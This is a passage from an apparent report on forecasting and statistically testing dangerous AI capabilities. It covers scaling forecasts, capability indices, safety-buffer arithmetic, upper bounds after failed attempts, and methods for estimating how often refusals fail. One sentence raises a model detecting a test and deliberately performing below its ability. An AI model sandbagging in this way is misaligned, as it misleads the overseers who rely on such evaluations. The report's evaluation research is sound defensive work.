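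To find out whether attention patterns caused the jumps, Baherwani and colleagues ran the same text through the first saved copy that could do a task and the copy saved just before it. They then replaced the attention patterns of selected heads in the earlier copy with those from the later one, changing nothing else. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the difference between the two copies, but replacing those of any single head did not.

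So the earlier copy already had most of what it needed and lacked only the right patterns. This is good evidence about the cause, but the patch can't be used to forecast an ability, because it requires patterns from a model that already has it. The patch also usually brought the ability forward by less than 1 percent of training, since Pythia's developers saved a copy every 1,000 steps out of 143,000 for most of the run.

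An artificial task helps explain why progress can stall for so long. The researchers trained small transformers to predict whether a hidden selection of input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. With 16 input bits, of which 8 mattered for each answer, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right bits, training finished in under 1,000 steps. On random inputs, knowing seven of the eight bits is no better than knowing none, so a nearly correct attention pattern doesn't improve the model's predictions. Tasks also became harder to learn when the relevant information was part of a longer text.

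These models are much smaller than PaLM, a model from 2022 that had about 1,300 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the study. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings carry over to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. But their experiments and those of Zhao and colleagues show that an ability can appear suddenly even under a smooth measure, which refutes the claim that emergence is always an artefact of scoring. They also show that chance affects when an ability appears.

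These findings are much harder to apply to an ability such as breaking into a network, which depends on many skills. If each skill adds a little to a model's performance, many small jumps could average out to gradual improvement. Baherwani and colleagues, following earlier work, use this averaging to explain how pretraining loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. But if a network attack needs every skill, the ability to carry it out appears only when the model acquires the last one. Neither team studied reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what frontier models can do.

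Larger models learned these elementary skills more reliably, and this pattern probably does carry over. It suggests that chance matters more the closer a skill is to the limit of what a model can learn, and dangerous-capability evaluations mainly test skills near that limit.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Developers need forecasts before there is a full theory of how abilities form, so researchers have also tried to predict test scores directly. Even multiple-choice scores are hard to predict, though the model only has to pick an option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the reasons for this difficulty in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).

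To get a multiple-choice score, the tester keeps only the model's probabilities for the listed options, rescales them to add up to 1, and gives a point if the correct option has the highest share. In this invented example, a larger model gets a question wrong that a smaller one got right:

| | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Two other options | Correct option's share | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
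| Smaller model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 each | 40% | Yes |
| Larger model | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 each | 37.5% | No |

The larger model gives the correct answer three times the probability, which is the kind of progress that scaling laws describe. It gets the question wrong because the probability of a plausible wrong answer rose even more. To forecast the score, a developer would also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options.

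Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect on five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the result tracked training compute. On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of questions. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the listed options reduced this to 40 percent of questions, and scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced it further.

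The Brier score, a smoother measure, had removed some of the jumps in the 2023 "mirage" paper, but it did not restore the lost predictability because it also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. A developer that wants scores it can forecast should therefore record the raw probability of the correct answer. This number is less useful for the safety case, since a model that assigns the correct answer three times the probability it did before may still give a would-be attacker the wrong one.

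### Fine-tuning small models to forecast larger ones

When every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got a signal from such models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to improve on a task at a weaker stage of pretraining than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and that more fine-tuning data makes the improvement begin even earlier.

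They describe a model's score with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, and B is the score at chance. E is the loss at which the ability emerges, and A is how steeply the score climbs after that. They then fit a curve for how E changes with D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

A forecaster fine-tunes weak models on different amounts of data, finds the loss at which performance begins to improve for each amount, and fits the constants k, α and C to the results. Extending the curve to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt can hold predicts the loss at which future models will show the ability without fine-tuning.

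The researchers tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models whose larger members had already acquired the abilities being forecast. They made their forecasts from saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which performed at or near chance, and checked the forecasts against the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They gradually withheld the strongest copies to see how far ahead the method could predict.

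| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a wide margin when converted to model size. In a separate case study on difficult programming problems, Snell and colleagues predicted that the LLaMA 2 family would acquire the ability to solve them at a loss 0.15 below that of its 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. If a difference of 0.15 corresponds to more than four times as many parameters, an error of 0.1 can correspond to more than twice as many. Nobody could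 check the case study's forecast because Meta never trained the larger model.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. A forecast that reaches 4.3 times ahead in compute would just cover that gap, but one that reaches 1.9 times ahead would not. The researchers could not tell beforehand which tasks would allow the longer forecast. They contrast their results with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which reached about 1,000 times ahead, but only for tasks on which smaller models had already begun to improve.

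It isn't clear why fine-tuning has this effect. It might speed up a change that pretraining would have brought about later, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. The difference matters for safety because, if the model already has the ability, the fine-tuned result is both a forecast and direct evidence that anyone able to fine-tune the model could use the ability today. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agent tasks, which require combining many skills. Most of the cyberattacks that developers worry about are tasks of this kind. The method also needs a test and training examples for the ability, so it can't forecast one that nobody has thought to test.

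### Learned predictors and small-scale experiments

Because many scores follow no simple formula, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to forecast them. The network learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each scored on 66 tasks at many points during training. Its inputs are the forecasted model's scores so far and the probabilities that model assigns to 256,000 pieces of text. The usual approach averages these probabilities into one loss figure, which discards information about which kinds of text the model is improving on.

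Given the first 20 percent of a new run, the network predicted scores for the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The standard S-shaped formula had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers supplied it with the true future loss. On unfamiliar model families, the formula's error was about four times its error on familiar ones. The network also gives a range for each forecast. These ranges were meant to contain 80 percent of the results and contained 77.6 percent.

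This is a clear advance, and a forecast from the first fifth of a run is roughly a fivefold extrapolation in compute. But an average over 66 tasks can hide a missed jump on one of them, which is the failure a safety team fears. A predictor that was perfect on 65 tasks and missed a 60-point jump on the last would have an average error of 0.9 points, lower than the actual result. The actual errors ranged from 0.5 points on a sentence-completion test to 5.3 on BoolQ, the reading test whose results were also irregular in the earlier study of 46 tasks.

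Some of the irregularity in scaling curves comes from too little tuning of the small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 combinations no law was visible, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. A law appeared at 64 and became accurate at 256.

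Small models need extensive tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A badly tuned small model can therefore make the next larger model look like a breakthrough. Developers can avoid this with little compute, since the smallest models train in under an hour on one graphics processor.

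Lourie and colleagues found that, even with good tuning, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss. Their method also predicts only loss. They assume that models with the same loss and pretraining data have the same abilities. A developer can use this assumption to infer that two models are alike, but not what either can do.

### Trend lines across many benchmarks

Forecasts for single tasks reach only a few times ahead in compute, so many analysts look at broader trends instead. A single benchmark makes a poor trend line because it starts out too hard and ends up too easy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method from the statistics of school exams. The method assumes that each model has one ability level C and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s, and that together they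 determine the score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose ability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50 percent. If s is 0.2, a model 5 points above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and one 10 points above it 88 percent. A computer finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the published scores at once. Two models can then share a scale even if they never took the same test, as long as scores from other models link their tests. The units are arbitrary, so a rise from 140 to 150 is not necessarily the same amount of progress as a rise from 150 to 160, and the scale does not measure danger.

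In Epoch AI's figures, the leading score rose from 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 15 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 153.1 has an uncertainty interval from 151.3 to 155.1. That range equals about three months of progress, so a single model's score can't be matched very precisely to a date on the trend.

The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. But one of the measures it examined, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. On WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers had not been training models for those conditions, which may be why progress did not speed up.

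For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) built a separate index from about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them measure exploit development, or turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

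Early comparisons had missed the gap between the two models for reasons a safety team could easily run into. Some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and several benchmarks were so close to saturation that neither model had much room to score higher. The difference became clear only after other researchers released harder tests. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding unknown flaws in source code, as opposed to exploiting known ones, and it could not say how large the advance in finding them was. A trend line of this kind can show a jump soon after it happens if hard enough tests exist by then.

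Anthropic uses its own version of the general index and has compared the slope of its models' scores before and after progress sped up. Its estimates of the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one range from 1.86 to 4.3. The range is wide because a slope fitted to a handful of recent models changes considerably with the date chosen for the break and with the few benchmarks still hard enough to measure the newest models.

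People who have looked at similar data also disagree about the shape of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter dprkay redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fitted quite well. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had already gone through a single, roughly twofold speed-up in 2024. Anthropic's came in late 2025. This might mean that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, not that AI had begun to accelerate AI research. Both are informal analyses of sparse data. The distinction matters because a one-time gain from a new training method should level off into a new steady trend, whereas a feedback loop would keep steepening it.

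METR's time horizon measures models in a more intuitive unit, the time skilled people take to complete a task. Testers record this time for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the researchers behind the measure. This doesn't mean that the model can work unsupervised for that long, or that it succeeds at every shorter task.

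METR originally found that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, METR's revised tests gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The estimate depends on which models are included. *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal newsletter, quotes a February 2026 METR estimate that the doubling time for models since 2023 is 122.6 days, with an interval from 99.6 to 149.1 days, or between 5.5-fold and 13-fold growth a year.

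### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss shows the largest acceleration. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The lines meet in February 2026, and the second is about seven times as steep as the first.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training.

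In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), another LessWrong commenter, offers a mundane explanation for the steep second line. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the pace should slow once the backlog runs out. This explanation is plausible and fits public remarks by OpenAI staff, and gw treats it as the default hypothesis without claiming that it is definitely true. A more basic doubt, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, is that the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of measurement, since OpenAI used a small set of its own code. Don't Worry About the Vase, which reports Ord's doubt, considers this possible but unlikely.

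The broader indices did not show the same change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation from a METR research note of 5 December. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a model with a much lower loss may not gain as much as expected from long chains of reasoning. METR says the note had less review than its usual research.

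Anthropic responded to OpenAI's figures by publishing its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Loss and benchmark indices can therefore change at different rates for months, and a safety team watching both won't know beforehand which better tracks the growth of a particular danger.

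### How growth uses up a safety buffer

Faster growth leaves less time between a warning sign and the danger it announces. A safety buffer has to cover the growth in ability before the developer's next test and during its response, and also allow for models that beat the trend and for errors in the test. In symbols, the buffer B has to satisfy:

B > r × (T + R) + J + e

Here r is the growth in ability per month, T is the number of months between tests, R is the number of months needed to put safeguards in place, J is the largest likely jump above the trend, and e is the measurement error.

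Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon on hacking tasks reaches 16 hours. It sets the warning level two doublings lower, at 4 hours, and tests every six months. In the worst case, today's model passes with a horizon just under 4 hours. The table shows what the developer would find at the next test. The figures for models ahead of the trend are based on the central and upper estimates for Mythos Preview.

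| Doubling time | Next model | Horizon at the next test | Time left before 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | On trend | 7.2 hours | 8 months |
| 3.5 months | On trend | 13 hours | 1 month |
| 7 months | 7 months ahead of trend | 14.5 hours | 1 month |
| 7 months | 13 months ahead of trend | 26 hours | None |

If the developer needs two months to install better safeguards, only the first row leaves enough time. The buffer and the testing schedule are the same in every row, so a policy that was adequate when the company wrote it can fail even if everyone follows it. Measurement error also reduces the margin. If today's test measures a horizon of 4 hours when the true horizon is 6, the eight months in the first row shrink to four.

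Anthropic's estimated slope ratios would also shorten the buffer. A buffer that would have lasted 12 months at the old pace lasts about six and a half months if progress is 1.86 times as fast, and less than three if it is 4.3 times as fast. A developer that tests every six months would catch the warning just in time at the low end of Anthropic's range and miss it at the high end. The dispute over jumps and slopes also matters here, because a one-off jump shortens the warning only once, while a steeper slope shortens it before every later threshold.

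A developer can respond by testing more often or by lowering the warning level. Frequent tests cost money and take staff time, and the more thorough ones run for weeks. A lower warning level sets off more alarms for models that are far from dangerous, which makes each alarm easier to dismiss.

Developers could also schedule tests by measured progress. Anthropic's 2023 policy did this in part by requiring a test after each fourfold increase in effective compute, which happens sooner when pretraining improves faster. This trigger would miss gains from better reinforcement learning or tools unless the developer counted those too, so it was sensible that the policy also required a test every three months. Even three months is nearly a full doubling period at the fastest rate in METR's estimates.

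Pachocki's proposal for shared standards would require a stop instead of a warning. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Safety would then no longer depend on running the next test before the next jump in capability, at least for the abilities that pretraining produces. Someone would still have to decide where to set the limits, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss, in a remark quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase.

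## What a run of failed attempts can prove statistically

Developers can't reliably forecast which abilities a new model will have, so they have to test the model itself. Often the result is a string of failures. Ten failures at a dangerous task prove very little about whether the model can do it, because a model that sometimes succeeds can also fail ten times in a row. A team can use basic statistics to calculate how often the model might still succeed.

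### From a clean record to an upper bound

Suppose every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and no attempt affects another. The developer chooses a tolerable success rate, p0, then runs n attempts and counts the successes, k. It uses a one-sided hypothesis test to try to reject the assumption that p is at least p0. It rejects this assumption only if a model with a success rate of p0 would have had at most a 5 percent chance of k or fewer successes.

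If there are no successes, the calculation is short. The chance of one failure is 1 − p, so the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate still compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance exactly 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate p is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For more than about 30 attempts, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in medicine to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody had in a trial. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has the side effect,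 the drug could still cause it in up to 1 patient in 500.

| Failures in a row | Success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

At 95 percent confidence, ten failures in a row can't rule out that a model succeeds a quarter of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 1 percent or higher takes 299 failures in a row, or 473 attempts if one of them succeeds.

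The 95 percent describes how reliable the test is. If the model's true success rate is p0 or higher, the developer will wrongly clear it at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that a particular model is dangerous also depends on other evidence. Ten failures are more reassuring for a model that also fails much easier tasks than for one that solves every task that is slightly easier.

The bound applies only to the model's success rate under the conditions of the test. Repeating the same test, however many times, cannot rule out Barnett and Thiergart's objection that a different prompt or tool might have produced a success.

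### Choosing the size of the test

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this framework to AI evaluations. They derive exact tests for any number of successes and calculate each test's power, here the chance that it will clear a model whose success rate really is below the threshold. Applying these tools to published data, they found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may have lacked the dangerous abilities, but the testers had too little data to support their claims. For example, a team that runs ten attempts can't show that the success rate is below 1 percent, even if every attempt fails.

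A safe model may not pass a test that requires 299 failures in a row. A model with a true success rate of 0.5 percent, half the tolerable rate, has only a 22 percent chance of passing. At a true rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is 74 percent. A developer that wants safe models to have a good chance of passing needs a larger test that allows a few successes.

The developer also needs to fix the rules in advance. Suppose it plans to clear a model only if all 299 attempts fail, sees one success, and extends the test to 473 attempts because one success is acceptable at that size. Each rule alone has an error rate of just under 5 percent, but using the second as a fallback gives a model with a 1 percent success rate a 7.6 percent chance of being wrongly cleared.

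A sequential test lets the tester stop early without this problem. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, in which the tester compares two possible success rates after every attempt. If the dangerous rate is 10 percent and the safe rate is 1 percent, a failure is 1.1 times as likely at the safe rate (0.99/0.90), and a success is one tenth as likely (0.01/0.10). The tester multiplies the ratios from each attempt, clears the model when the product reaches 20, and declares it dangerous when the product falls to 1/20.

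In this example, 32 failures in a row are enough to clear the model, and an early success means the tester needs 24 more failures. Testing a model with a true success rate of 1 percent takes about 40 attempts on average, compared with 61 for a fixed-size test that keeps both kinds of error below 5 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40 percent when the ability is absent. This helps when each attempt is an expensive run lasting hours, but testing against a 0.1 percent threshold still takes many attempts.

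Most developers test for many abilities at once, which gives them more chances to wrongly clear a model. If a model could do each of 20 dangerous tasks 1 percent of the time, and the developer ran a separate 299-attempt test for each, the chance that at least one test wrongly cleared it would be about 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the permitted error for each falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and clearing the model takes 597 failures in a row instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt the Simes correction, which is less strict because it ranks the results and relaxes the standard further down the list.

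No correction is necessary if the developer will release the model only when all 20 tests clear it. A model with any one of the abilities would still have to be cleared by the test for that ability, so its chance of release is at most 5 percent. The correction matters when the developer acts on each result separately, for instance by removing biological safeguards because the biology test cleared the model.

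### Rare successes and large numbers of attempts

A 1 percent success rate matters when an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a rate of 1 percent gives a 63 percent chance over 100 attempts. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a million attempts would produce about 100 successes.

A developer could use this formula to choose p0. Suppose it expects attackers to make 1,000 serious attempts over the model's lifetime and accepts a 5 percent chance that any of them will succeed. The tolerable success rate is then about 1 in 19,500, and the developer would need about 58,000 failures in a row to show that the model's rate is lower. That is about 58 times the number of attacks the test is meant to cover, and at $100 a run it would cost $5.8 million.

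The relevant number of attempts is much smaller than a model's total use, since most users never ask for anything dangerous. Rare successes help an attacker most when they are easy to recognise. Someone breaking into a server knows at once when an attack has worked, so 99 failures are only a minor setback. Someone following laboratory instructions might spend weeks on each wrong answer and never learn which step was wrong.

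Public safety benchmarks are large enough to detect common problems but too small for rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the sizes of eight test suites with these requirements. Seven had at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1 percent rate, but the largest had 2,100, short of the 2,995 needed for a 0.1 percent rate. Most of the suites test whether a model will give harmful answers rather than whether it can, but the same formula applies.

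AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer 0.1 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of getting through all 520 without one, and a model with half that rate has a 77 percent chance, so a clean run hardly helps to tell the two apart. Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, recommends that developers report the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers (0.57 percent for a clean run of AdvBench) instead of just saying that they saw no harmful output.

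#### Dividing a long task into milestones

Testers can sometimes learn more from fewer attempts by dividing a long task into milestones and starting the model from a prepared state at each one. If the model must pass four milestones in a row and has at most a 10 percent chance at each, its chance of passing all four is at most 1 in 10,000.

The number of attempts such a result covers depends heavily on what happens after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a published test in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each failed ten times at each of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts an attacker could make before the upper bound on the chance of completing the task, at 97.5 percent confidence, exceeded 1 percent. Counting each try at one milestone as an attempt, the limit is 185 if every failure sends the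 attacker back to the beginning, but only 10 if the attacker keeps the progress already made.

The second assumption is often more realistic for cyberattacks, because an intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also had to assume that models do at least as well from the prepared states as from states they reach on their own, and that there is no other route to the goal. Højmark and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence against relying on such assumptions. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, they found that the milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many real-world tasks.

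### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Researchers can also reduce the number of attempts by measuring how close each failure came to a success. A researcher who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers does not need to sample a million answers to find that a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a specific harmful sentence.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast the most dangerous prompt in a large set from a much smaller one. They call the chance that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Only the highest of these probabilities matter much for the forecast, and they found that these tend to follow a simple rule as the number of prompts n grows:

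−log(−log p(n)) = c × log n + d

Here p(n) is the highest elicitation probability expected among n prompts. The researchers fit the constants c and d to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set, then extend the line.

In a hypothetical example, the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of working, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the most dangerous of 10,000 will work about 1 time in 460, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1 time in 60. An attacker with enough different prompts could get a harmful output fairly easily, though the developer would probably have seen none in the original test.

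Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions.

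Overall, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86 percent of the misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of just the most dangerous ones.

Nearly three quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, averaging under 2 percentage points. But they would be serious for a safety team that wants to know whether a risk is 1 in a million or 1 in 300.

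Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, so they missed other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a keyword specific to the substance. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous prompt would work more than half the time.

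The largest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in prompts, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. The test prompts also came from the same source as the ones being forecast. Real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails, and Jones and colleagues did not test for this.

The method is better suited to finding gaps in a model's refusals than to proving that it lacks an ability. The models could often produce the answer but had been trained not to give it. When an agent has to take hundreds of actions to attack a network, no single probability describes the whole attack, and testers usually have to run it to see whether it works.

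Researchers have since found ways to estimate rare behaviour without access to the model's probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with repeated stages. Each stage finds the prompts that produce the most severe responses, then searches near them for prompts that produce worse ones. If each stage keeps the most severe tenth, for example, three stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long outputs.

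This works because length varies by degree, so the search can measure whether it is getting closer. A test that records only whether an attack succeeded doesn't show which failed attempts came closer to success. The estimates also apply to an artificial set of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution that they don't show how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

### What the bound covers

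All these calculations depend on what counts as an independent attempt. If a developer runs each of 30 hacking tasks ten times and the model fails every time, it has 300 failures. But if the model always fails a given task for the same reason, repeating the task adds almost nothing. The 300 failures are then closer to 30 independent results, so the upper bound on the model's success rate is closer to 9.5 percent than to 1 percent.

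Benchmarks have a milder version of this problem because they often contain many prompts written from one template. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur similarly argues that a human expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each one in response to the last, has made only one attempt.

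Even when attempts are independent, the developer learns only about tasks like the ones in the test. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that an agent's success rate is an average over a set of tasks, so it changes when the mix of tasks changes. Nobody can draw a random sample from all possible future attacks. Running more attempts tightens the bound on the success rate for the chosen tasks, but it doesn't make those tasks more representative of future attacks.

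Claims about every possible input are even harder to support. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that testers who see only a system's inputs and outputs can't in general certify that it follows a rule in every case, even when the system is a simple logic circuit of limited size. A developer can estimate how often a model fails on a known mix of prompts, but can't use a finite sample to show that no prompt will make it fail.

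The bound also applies only to the settings used in the test. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled one model's answers to the same prompt at two temperatures (temperature controls how random the answers are). They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Better tools or more computing power can raise the success rate much further, so a developer can't apply the bound to an attacker who has either.

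Developers can check whether a test would have found the ability by running it on a model known to have it. Kaur gives the example of a red team (testers who try to make a model misbehave) that succeeds in 90 percent of its campaigns against unsafe models and 10 percent against acceptable ones. One failed campaign is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. If an unsafe model behaves harmfully on 0.1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on half as many, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. Skilled testers may therefore be more useful than a longer list of prompts, unless the new model detects the test and performs below its ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models with known abilities for this purpose but almost never report how often their tests detect those abilities.

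*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. The statistics support the narrower claim that a particular model, with a particular set of tools and budget, rarely succeeds at tasks like those tested. This can be useful evidence if the developer has tried hard to make the model succeed and any real attacker would have to complete the same tasks.

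A run of failed attempts by one model is not evidence about a larger successor. In the earlier example of a 30-step task, the model that gets 80 percent of the steps right has a 69 percent chance of failing the whole task 299 times in a row. After those failures, the developer would be correct to conclude that the model's success rate is below 1 percent. But a successor that gets 95 percent of the steps right would complete the task about one time in five.

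## Audits of the benchmarks themselves

Even when a developer runs enough attempts to measure a model's success rate precisely, faulty tasks or scoring can lead it to the wrong conclusion. Researchers have begun to audit benchmarks for such faults, which can push a score above or below the model's real ability. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a score that is too low is the more serious error, because the developer may then release a dangerous model without safeguards. A score that is too high leads to unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release. In tests of good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, a score that is too high is the more serious error, because developers treat a high score as evidence of safety.

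### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures how common saturation is among 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports on their own models and from widely cited papers. It also looks for links between saturation and 14 benchmark properties, such as age, size and who wrote the questions.

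For each benchmark, they took the gap between the best model's score, s1, and the fifth-best model's score, s5. They divided it by the gap's standard error, SE, which describes how much the gap could vary by chance:

R = (s1 − s5) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks reached that level, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or more.

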